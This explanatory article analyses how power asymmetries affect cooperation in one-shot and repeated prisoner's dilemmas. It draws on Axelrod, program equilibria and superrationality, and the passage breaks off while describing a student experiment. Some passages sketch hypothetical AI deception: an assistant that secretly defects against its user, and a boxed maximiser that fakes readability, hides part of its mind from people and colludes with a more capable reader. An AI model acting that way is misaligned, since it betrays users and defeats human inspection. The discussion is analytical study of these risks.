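# The prisoner's dilemma between unequal players: should a cooperator treat the strong and the weak differently?

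## What is the prisoner's dilemma, and what makes one player stronger than another?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to give something up to help the other. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and refusing to help "defecting". Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

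According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Staying silent is the cooperative move because the other player is the accomplice, not the prosecutor.

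Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, observe that most research on reciprocity between two parties has dealt with equals, although differences in power are common in human and animal life and in dealings between people and AI systems. When players are unequal, someone who wants to cooperate without becoming a victim must also decide whether it should matter that the other player is stronger or weaker.

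### The payoffs

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who did much to make the game famous, used the payoffs below in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Later work often uses them too. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P), and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (S). Any game in which T > R > P > S has the same structure.

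If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So Row should defect in either case, and the same reasoning applies to Column. When both defect, they get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. For the repeated game, Axelrod adds the condition that R must exceed the average of T and S, so that the players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. In this table, taking turns would bring each player an average of only 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

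Two very unequal players can be in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because the argument for defecting does not depend on how their payoffs compare. Row's four payoffs could be a hundred times as large as Column's, and both players would still do better by defecting. In Axelrod's example, a journalist wants another inside story and an official wants a policy argument presented favorably, and these rewards need not be in the same units.

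The donation game is a simpler version that makes it easier to see where inequality comes in. A cooperator gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c, and a defector gives nothing and bears no cost. In *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) write the payoffs as T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, which form a prisoner's dilemma whenever b > c > 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. A player's own move determines only whether that player bears the cost, and everything the player receives depends on the other's move. McAvoy and Hauert then give each player a separate b and c. When two such players cooperate, each gets the other's b minus their own c, and a "strong" cooperator is one who gives a larger benefit or cooperates at a lower cost.

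### Playing again

The argument for defecting holds if the players meet only once, or if they know how many rounds they will play. In the second case, neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before it to earn goodwill. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The best strategy can change when the players don't know which round will be the last. Let w, the continuation probability, be the chance after each round that the same two players meet for another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so with w = 0.9 they can expect ten. (Axelrod's own w also allows for people caring less about later payoffs.) Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. A partner who always cooperates can expect 3 points in each of ten rounds, or 30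 in total. One who always defects can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine, or 14. One who alternates between defection and cooperation can expect about 26. With these numbers, a selfish player does best against tit-for-tat by always cooperating.

Axelrod shows that when w is high enough, no strategy, including tit-for-tat, is best against every opponent. Always defecting is the best reply to a player who always defects, but never defecting is the best reply to one who cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again.

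Axelrod asked game theorists for computer programs and ran a tournament between them to find out what does well against a mixture of opponents. The first tournament had fourteen entries, plus a program that moved at random. Each game lasted 200 moves, so two players who always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two who always defected would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points. Axelrod published an analysis and invited new entries, and received sixty-two from six countries. The new entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, but it won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it retaliates only once for each defection, and other players can easily recognise what it is doing.

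Tit for Two Tats is more patient than Tit for Tat, since it defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod worked out that it would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, where it finished twenty-fourth because other entrants had written programs to exploit patient rules. One of these, Tester, defected on the first move to see how the other player would respond. If the other player didn't retaliate, Tester cooperated briefly and then defected every second move.

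Tit-for-tat is also somewhat more famous than its record justifies. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs, and a similar but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen won most of the others. When one move in a hundred went wrong by accident, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten of the original field. In a larger tournament of 272 strategies, no original entry finished higher than sixteenth. Knight and colleagues think Axelrod's field was unusually favorable to tit-for-tat because it was highly cooperative and many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or work well with it. The programs also played as equals, all with the same payoff table.

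### What "stronger" can mean

Colnaghi and colleagues define power broadly as asymmetric control over another person's outcomes. This covers several abilities that Axelrod ruled out. He assumed that players cannot bind themselves to a threat or a promise, be sure what the other is about to do, eliminate the other or leave, or change the other's payoffs. If only one player can do any one of these things, that player has an advantage the standard game leaves out. Unequal payoffs, which the standard game does allow, also give one player an advantage.

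The simplest kind of strength is being able to give more. Colnaghi and colleagues model it with a donation game in which the strong player's help is worth (1 + α)b and the weak player's (1 − α)b, where α measures the power asymmetry and the cost c of helping is the same for both. If b = 3, c = 1 and α = 1/3, the strong player's help is worth 4 points and the weak player's 2. When both cooperate, the strong player gets less than the weak one, here 1 point rather than 3, because it gives more help than it receives. It is stronger in the sense that its choice has a larger effect on the other player's payoff, 4 points rather than 2.

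A second kind of strength needs an extra stage after each round, in which either player may give up points to take points away from the other. Suppose the stronger player removes 3 points for each point given up, and the weaker player removes only 1. In Axelrod's table, a player gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator. The stronger player can more than erase that gain by giving up 1 point, while the weaker player must give up at least 2 to erase it. Tit-for-tat by itself doesn't include this kind of punishment, because it only withholds help from a defector.

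A player can also be stronger because they have a better alternative to playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out, which gives both players a payoff between P and R. Defecting is then no longer the best reply to every move, because leaving a defector is better than defecting against them. Leaving is worth the same to two equal players, but it is worth more to an employer with a queue of applicants than to a worker with no other offer. Suppose it is worth 2 points to the employer and 0 to the worker. If both end up defecting, for 1 point each, the employer will leave, while the worker would rather stay.

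Another kind of strength is the ability to destroy the other player, or to survive a fight that the other would not, because it can end the repeated game. When a small country answers every hostile act in kind, its large neighbour loses 2 points a round, the difference between R and P, for as long as they keep meeting. But if the neighbour can wipe the small country out, there may be no next round in which to retaliate.

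The remaining advantage comes from knowledge and commitment. A player who can tell that the other is using Tit for Two Tats can defect every second round without provoking retaliation, and will average 4 points a round to the other's 1.5. Commitment can give a similar advantage even when the victim sees what is happening. A player might publicly bind itself to defect every second round, and to defect for good if the other ever defects. The other then gets 1.5 points a round by putting up with this and, in a long game, little more than 1 by resisting. Axelrod thought a reputation for this sort of bullying was the best one to have, but hard to acquire because the bully must first get through many unrewarding fights.

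These abilities need not go together. A rich invalid can give a great deal but may be unable to punish anyone, while an armed robber can punish but may have little to give. Colnaghi and colleagues warn that different sources of power may affect cooperation differently, so a finding about one may not hold for another. They also distinguish lasting power from power that depends on the situation. In one of their models, some individuals are always strong and others always weak. In another, everyone is equally likely to be in the strong or the weak position, which they think is closer to daily life, where people's sense of their own power varies mostly with the situation. A player whose position changes will sometimes be treated the way the strong treat the weak, which never happens to a player who is always strong.

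### Three policies

A cooperator who can see how strong the other player is has three main policies to choose from. The first is power-independent, which means ignoring strength and playing tit-for-tat with everybody. The other two are power-contingent, which means treating opponents differently depending on whether the opponent is stronger, weaker or equal. One of these is more patient than tit-for-tat with the weak and less patient with the strong. For instance, it might play Tit for Two Tats with weaker players and answer each defection by a stronger player with two defections. The other is the Opportunist's, which is to defect on weaker players and play tit-for-tat with the rest.

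| What the other player did last | Same reciprocity for all | Patient with the weak, strict with the strong | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Weaker, defected once | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Stronger, cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate, once any punishment is over | Cooperate |
| Stronger, defected once | Defect | Defect twice | Defect |

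Axelrod described a strategy similar to the Opportunist's in 1984. Everyone in his example bullies those below them and is meek towards those above. The bully defects every other round and never forgives a player who defects back, while the meek player cooperates unless the other defects twice in a row. This strategy is gentler on the weak than the Opportunist, who never cooperates with them, and much more submissive towards the strong.

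"Reward the weak when they cooperate and punish the strong when they defect" describes what tit-for-tat already does. It returns a weak cooperator's help in the next round and withholds help from a strong defector, as it would with anyone else. The advocate of patience wants to go further and has to defend the second and fourth rows of the table, where a weak player's defection goes unanswered and a strong player's defection draws extra punishment. The Opportunist departs from tit-for-tat in the first row, by defecting on a weak player who has just cooperated.

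How much a cooperator loses by overlooking a defection depends on how the other player is weak. In the unequal donation game above, a weak player who defects withholds help worth 2 points, and a strong one withholds 4, so the cooperator loses less by overlooking the weak player's defection. But a player who is weak only because they have no alternative to their current partner may be able to do as much harm by defecting as any other player.

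## Does an opponent's strength change the best choice in a single game?

When two players meet only once, neither can repay help or withhold it in a later round, so tit-for-tat and its more patient variants don't apply. An opponent's strength can change a player's best choice only by changing the payoffs or by linking the opponent's move to the player's own.

### Larger stakes

Suppose Row has ten times as much at stake as Column. Multiplying Row's payoffs in Axelrod's table by ten gives this game:

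| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 30, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 50, 0 | 10, 1 |

Defecting is still better for both players, and each needs to know only their own payoffs to see this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

The dilemma can persist even when one player is no longer tempted to defect on a cooperator. Suppose Row gets 25 instead of 50 for doing so. Row would now rather cooperate with a cooperator, but would still defect on a defector. Column does better by defecting whatever Row does, and Row, who knows this, defects too.

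Having more at stake is also different from being stronger. In the table, Column's choice changes Row's payoff by 30 or 40 points, while Row's choice changes Column's by 3 or 4. If the points are comparable, Column has more control over the other player's outcome, which makes Column the stronger player in Colnaghi and colleagues' sense.

Many people still feel that a large difference in stakes should affect the choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) presents an invented case meant to provoke that feeling. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. A paperclip maximiser, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist, wants the same substance to make a few more. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Each can cooperate or try to seize more of the substance, but trying to seize it destroys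 some of it.

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Yudkowsky objects that years in prison are not the players' real payoffs in the usual story, because most people care a little about a fellow prisoner. In his version, people play against a paperclip maximiser, and neither side has any sympathy for the other's goal. Giving up a billion lives for two paperclips seems outrageous, but the maximiser cares as little about lives as people do about paperclips. If both sides defect, one billion people live, compared with two billion if both cooperate. When readers took the story as a case for defecting, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he would defect.

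Unequal stakes do matter to someone who cares about the other player. Suppose the points measure welfare on a common scale, and a player values each of the other's points at k of their own. In Axelrod's original table, cooperating is best whatever the other does once k is above 2/3. If Row's payoffs are multiplied by ten, Column's k only has to be above 1/15, because giving up 2 points can bring Row 30. Row's k has to be nearly 7, because Row may have to give up 20 points to bring Column 3. A little goodwill can therefore lead the low-stakes player to cooperate without changing the high-stakes player's choice. Payoffs should already include everything a player cares about, as one commenter told Yudkowsky, so a player with enough goodwill isn't strictly in a prisoner's dilemma.

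### When the strong player can predict the weak one

A different kind of strength is the ability to predict. Suppose the strong player can tell what the weak player will do and may answer in kind, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting on a defector. Let p be the weak player's credence, or degree of confidence, that the strong player will do this. Suppose that otherwise the strong player simply defects. A weak player who defects then gets P for certain, and one who cooperates gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is better when

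pR + (1 − p)S > P, which means p > (P − S)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 3, 0 and 1, p must be above 1/3. The temptation payoff T does not affect this threshold because the weak player can never defect against a cooperator.

Multiplying the weak player's payoffs by ten leaves this threshold at 1/3, but the threshold falls if the strong player's help is worth more. In the unequal donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and α = 1/3, the strong player's help is worth 4 points, so the weak player needs a credence of only 1/4 before cooperating. If the weak player were the predictor instead, the strong player would need a credence of 1/2, because the weak player's help is worth only 2 points.

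A strong player that can predict a weak one's cooperation still has no reason to return it, because it gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, which means running the other's program to see what it will do. Under the paper's assumptions, the simulator then makes whichever move gives it the highest payoff, which in a prisoner's dilemma is always to defect.

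The strong player would have a reason to cooperate if the weak player cooperated only with those who would do the same. But a weak player who assigns a fixed probability of, say, one half to the strong player cooperating will cooperate with every strong player that looks the same from outside, so a strong player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, describes a person who has locked a paperclip maximiser in a box. The person guesses that there is a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe if released, decides that a quarter of the universe on average is a good deal, and opens the box. A treacherous maximiser would have looked the same and been released too, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as an honest one. According to Soares, the person can trade only by understanding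 the maximiser well enough to tell which kind it is. He suspects that anyone who understood minds that well could build an AI system that wanted to help in the first place.

### What the strong player gains by being readable

If the obstacle is that the weak player can't check on the strong one, a strong player who wants cooperation should make checking possible. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. Bobble is the strong player because only it can betray the other. Without any way to check, Alice will most likely keep her money in the bank, and neither side will gain anything.

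Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant without checking, while Bobble has the assistant defect 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If the check cost $3,000, Alice would check just as often, but Bobble would have the assistant defect only 3% of the time. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists, and the scheme depends on the assistant being unable to tell a simulation from the real game.

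So a strong player can profit from being open to inspection. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) adds that such a player might make its agent easier to understand or pay part of the cost of simulating it. Soares agrees that an honest maximiser has a strong incentive to be readable, but thinks that a dishonest one has an even stronger incentive to seem readable. The dishonest maximiser could leave a small part of its mind too obscure for people to follow but clear to a more capable reader, then cooperate with that reader and betray the people. If the weak player can't read the strong one, the strong one might still hand over something before the weak player has to choose.

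### Programs that read each other

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, go further by making each player a program that reads the other's source code before it chooses. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting something else. But Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that this cooperation is fragile. Two charities whose AI systems handle different causes may need different code, and a strong player and a weak one are even less likely to run the same program.

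FairBot can cooperate with programs that aren't copies of it. It searches for a proof, in a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects, so it can't cooperate with a defector unless the system proves something false. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. The system can prove this from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

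FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits the program that always cooperates. A weak player facing a strong PrudentBot therefore gains nothing by cooperating with everybody, and has to make its cooperation depend on what the other player will do.

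To justify the exploitation, Barasz and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma against a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues concede that the payoffs would be different for someone who cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends. The example therefore doesn't show that it is right to exploit a weak person who helps everyone.

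Programs can cooperate in this way even if they use different programming languages or, within limits, different systems of logic. Unequal reasoning power can still prevent cooperation. A practical FairBot can only search for proofs up to some length. If the weaker program stops searching too soon, it will defect, and the stronger one will defect too because it can't prove that the weaker one cooperates. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of increasingly slow cooperative programs. Any program of the type they study that defects against a constant defector will also fail to cooperate with the slowest of these. Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, partly because their setting assumes that the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability.

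Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an even simpler program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates without running another. Each simulation above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. But each player must be able to run the other's program, and a weak player may be unable to if the strong player's program is much larger.

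### Cooperating with those who are similar

Reading a whole program may be unnecessary. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) let each program see only one number, which measures how differently the two programs make the current decision. In their simplest example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no larger than that threshold. The difference is measured as the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

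If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and get 3 each. If one player lowers their threshold to 0.9, they defect 20% of the time. The other player then sees a difference greater than 1, and so defects, 10% of the time. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the first player's average payoff from 3 to 2.9.

This works because the other player's help is worth enough. In the example, a player gives up 1 point to help, and the other player gains 3. Suppose instead that the strong player's help is worth 4.5 points and the weak player's 1.5, which is the unequal donation game with α = 1/2. If the strong player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it gives up 0.2 fewer points by helping less and loses only 0.15 points of the weak player's help. It therefore gains by becoming less like its partner, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

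Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit them to. These include lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating and the other cooperating two thirds of the time. They can rule these out only under extra conditions, including that the two players have the same moves and payoffs. So when the players are unequal, their result doesn't guarantee that the strong one will cooperate as often as the weak one.

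Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this sort of cooperation in a more complicated version of the game. In all 26 runs, networks that learned only to do well against each other generally ended up defecting. When each network was first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score was about −2.8, where full cooperation would have scored −1 and full defection −5. Both networks had the same payoffs and training method, so the experiment didn't test how a strong and a weak network would fare.

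### Reasoning alike

Two players may not need to inspect each other if each can work out that they will choose alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called choosing on this assumption superrationality. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes asking twenty friends by letter for a single move to play against the other nineteen, with Axelrod's payoffs in dollars. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued that if the problem has a rational answer, all rational players will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. They will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and they do better if they all cooperate. But fourteen of the friends, including Axelrod, defected. They got $43 each, and the six cooperators got $15 each.

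Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, made the standard objection that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he could treat the others' moves as fixed. This is the view of causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. Hofstadter replied that the argument for cooperating holds even if the others' answers are already on your desk in sealed envelopes. If everyone were solving the same division problem and you corrected a mistake in your work, you would expect to find the corrected answer in the other envelopes too, though their contents hadn't changed. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still defect, because expecting more of the others to have cooperated doesn't cause more of them to cooperate.

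Evidential decision theory judges an act by what you should expect given that you choose it. Let m be the chance that the other player makes the same move as you. Then you can expect 3m by cooperating and 5(1 − m) + m by defecting, so you should cooperate if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. This is much higher than the earlier threshold of 1/3 because the other player may now cooperate when you defect. For a causal decision theorist, the chance that the other player cooperates is the same whichever move you make, so defecting is always better.

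The disagreement also affects a weak player whose opponent can predict its move. If the strong player waits to see the move, the weak player's choice causes the answer, and the calculation with p holds under both theories. If the strong player has already made its prediction and acted on it, a causal decision theorist will say that the weak player's choice can no longer influence either. Newcomb's problem has the same structure: a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a thousand dollars in an open one. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the prisoner's dilemma is a two-sided version of this problem. Someone who designs a program before the strong player reads it can avoid the dispute, because the design causes the prediction.

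Conitzer and Oesterheld think that the question could become practical for AI systems, since different people may use copies of the same software to act for them. The case for superrationality is much weaker for unequal players than for such copies, which are as alike as two players can be. Hofstadter required each player to recognise that the situation is symmetric and that the others are equally able. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, formalised the idea, but only for symmetric games. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational thinking to other games, but assumes that the players predict each other perfectly.

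Differences in ability weaken the link between the two players' choices because the strong player may think of something that the weak one can't. Two schoolchildren get the same answer to a division problem because both can do it, but a novice's chess move is a poor guide to what a grandmaster would play. The strong player may also be able to predict the weak one's choice without reasoning in the same way, and can then treat it as fixed. Hofstadter observed that people defect in the hope that the other player is "dumber" and will make the opposite choice, and a player who really is much cleverer has better grounds for that hope.

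Different payoffs weaken the link between the players' choices even if both reason equally well. Consider a donation game where the strong player's help is worth 4, the weak player's help is worth 2, and helping costs 1. Let m be the probability that both players make the same move. Under evidential decision theory, the weak player should cooperate if m is above 62.5%, but the strong player should cooperate only if m is above 75%. If both start by thinking that m is 70%, the weak player has a reason to cooperate and the strong player has a reason to defect, so they should no longer expect to make the same move. Once the weak player realizes this, it should defect too.

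Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten doesn't cause this problem, since it leaves that player's threshold unchanged. But it can give superrational players a reason not to both cooperate. Suppose both players know that they were equally likely to end up as Row or as Column in the table where Row's payoffs are ten times as large. Before learning their roles, each could expect 16.5 points if both cooperate, and 25 if Row defects and Column cooperates. Both would therefore choose the second arrangement, and a Column player who stuck to it would accept 0 so that Row could get 50.

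That sacrifice makes sense only if the roles could have been reversed and the other player would then have done the same. In Yudkowsky's story, the paperclip maximiser would have to let people take the substance because it might instead have faced a game with billions of paperclips at stake against a few human lives. In that game, people would have to be willing to give up those lives. A single lopsided game gives no evidence that either condition holds. Some writers have nevertheless applied superrationality to civilisations too far apart to meet.

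## When can tit-for-tat keep unequal players cooperating?

A player who defects in a repeated game gains at once but may lose the other player's cooperation later. Inequality can change both the gain and the loss, and its effect depends on what makes a player strong. This section mainly covers the donation game in which the strong player's help is worth more than the weak player's. The answer can differ when a player is strong because they give up less by helping, or because they have a better alternative.

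### How patient each player must be

Suppose two players cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for good. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round. One who defects gets T once and P from then on. If w is the continuation probability, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which means w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for w is 1/2. Below that, no strategy can make steady cooperation worthwhile, because a player who always defects gets at least P in every round, whatever the other player does.

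Tit-for-tat must also meet a second condition because it forgives. A player facing it can defect, cooperate in the next round to restore cooperation, and then defect again. Steady cooperation does at least as well as this alternation only if w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with Axelrod's payoffs. At w = 0.6, for example, a player can expect 7.5 points against tit-for-tat by always cooperating and 7.8 by alternating. In the donation game, both conditions become w ≥ c/b.

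Players may also care less about later rounds than about the present one. If the chance of another round is 0.9 and a player values the next round 0.8 times as much as this one, that player's patience, the number to compare with the threshold, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Cooperation lasts only if each player's patience clears that player's own threshold, however patient the other player is.

Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten, or adding ten points to each, changes neither threshold. So a player can have far more at stake than the other, or be far richer, and still be no harder to keep cooperating. Inequality matters when it changes how much a player gains by defecting relative to what they lose afterwards.

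### The player with less to gain

In the donation game of Colnaghi and colleagues, both players give up c to help, but the strong player receives only (1 − α)b in return, while the weak player receives (1 + α)b. The strong player therefore needs w to exceed c/((1 − α)b), and the weak player needs it to exceed only c/((1 + α)b). With b = 1 and c = 0.4, these thresholds are 0.4/(1 − α) for the strong player and 0.4/(1 + α) for the weak player.

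| Power asymmetry (α) | Strong player's threshold | Weak player's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | none below 1 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.6, the strong player gains 0.4 from the weak player's help and loses 0.4 by helping. Mutual cooperation then leaves the strong player with nothing, the same as mutual defection, so it has no reason to cooperate, however patient it is. If α is any higher, the strong player does worse when both cooperate than when both defect, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

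The strong player is harder to keep cooperating because tit-for-tat works by withholding help, and the weak player has little help to withhold. At α = 0.5, the weak player loses 1.5 points a round if the strong one stops helping, while the strong player loses only 0.5 if the weak one stops.

Clearing the threshold isn't enough to get cooperation started, either. Colnaghi and colleagues model a population in which everybody either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and the strategy that earns more becomes more common. Universal defection is stable however high w is. With w = 0.9 and no asymmetry, their equations imply that tit-for-tat earns more than defecting once about 7% of potential partners also play it. At α = 0.5, a weak player does better with tit-for-tat once 4% of the strong play it, but a strong player does better with it only once 44% of the weak play it.

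Strength that comes from a better alternative has a similar effect. In the earlier example, leaving is worth 2 points a round to the employer and 0 to the worker. If they play with Axelrod's payoffs and the employer walks out after any defection, these values replace P. The employer's threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 0.67, and the worker's becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. The employer's is higher because the employer again has less to lose if cooperation breaks down.

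But a player who is strong because they lose little by helping is easier to keep cooperating, since that loss is the numerator of their threshold. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, study a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows and is then split equally. Each player has an endowment, which limits their contribution, and a productivity, which multiplies it. Suppose two players have equal endowments and productivities of 1.5 and 1.1. For each point the more productive player contributes, both players get 0.75 back, so the contributor loses 0.25 and the other gains 0.75. When the less productive player contributes a point, they lose 0.45 and the other gains 0.55. Dividing each player's loss by their gain from the other's contribution gives thresholds of 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45,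 for the more productive player and 0.45/0.75, or 0.6, for the less productive one.

The more productive player gives more and receives less, just like the strong player in Colnaghi and colleagues' game. But this player also gets back a larger part of their own contribution, and with two players this always outweighs the smaller return from the other. So "the strong player is the weak link" holds when helping costs both players the same, but not for players who can give more in general.

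### Sharing the gains

In Colnaghi and colleagues' game, two cooperators together gain 2b − 2c whatever the value of α, which is 1.2 points a round with the numbers above. At α = 0.5, the weak player gets 1.1 of these points and the strong player gets 0.1, so the weak player has enough to give the strong player some points in return for continued cooperation.

Suppose the weak player adds a transfer t, such as a sum of money, whenever it cooperates, and withholds it along with its help when it defects. The strong player now receives (1 − α)b + t for its help, and the weak player pays c + t for the help it gets. The thresholds become

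c/((1 − α)b + t) for the strong player and (c + t)/((1 + α)b) for the weak one.

A larger transfer lowers the first threshold and raises the second, so the best transfer for stability makes them equal. At α = 0.5, a transfer of t ≈ 0.33 makes both thresholds about 0.48 instead of 0.8 and 0.27. The strong player then gets about 0.43 a round and the weak player about 0.77.

An equal split would take a transfer of 0.5, giving each player 0.6 a round, but it would raise the weak player's threshold to 0.6 and make the weak player more likely to defect than the strong one. A transfer can also make cooperation possible where it wasn't before. At α = 0.6, a transfer of 0.4 lowers both thresholds to 0.5. Even if the weak player's help is worth almost nothing, a transfer of about 0.72 brings both thresholds to 0.56, though the weak player is then buying help rather than exchanging it.

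The remedy works only if the weak player has something to give, and a very poor player may not. It also doesn't determine how much the weak player pays. At w = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the weak player would still rather pay 0.95 than lose the strong player's help, although this would leave it only 0.15 a round.

Changing what each player starts with can also balance the thresholds. In the example with productivities of 1.5 and 1.1, Hübner and colleagues' formula for the most resilient division gives the more productive player about 53% of the total endowment. This lowers the joint threshold from 0.6 to 0.52, because the less productive player now has less to contribute and more to receive. Giving the more productive player an even larger share would let the pair produce more, but cooperation would then require more patience. Hübner and colleagues find that, in groups of any size, the division that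 produces the most is always more unequal than the one that makes cooperation easiest to sustain.

Players who can't make transfers might take turns instead. Suppose the weak player helps every round and the strong player helps every second round, and each stops helping for good if the other breaks the arrangement. At α = 0.5, the strong player's average payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a round. The strong player then needs a w of about 0.52 and the weak player about 0.67, so the joint threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. But the strong player's help is worth more, and giving it half as often reduces the pair's total from 1.2 points a round to 0.65. Ordinary tit-for-tat also can't follow this arrangement, because it would treat the strong player's rounds off as defections.

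*Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) examines whether unequal players gain by varying their contributions from round to round. When one player is more productive than all the others, varying contributions can give the group a higher return on each point contributed. But it raises the group's total payoff only if players can save part of their endowment for later rounds.

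### What people do when payoffs are unequal

*Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007) tested whether unequal payoffs alone reduce cooperation. Fifty-four students at the University of Bonn each played 40 rounds with the same partner, knowing both players' payoffs. In nine pairs, both players had payoffs of 18, 12, 6 and 0 for T, R, P and S. In another nine, both had 12, 8, 4 and 0. In the last nine, one player had the higher payoffs and the other had the lower ones.

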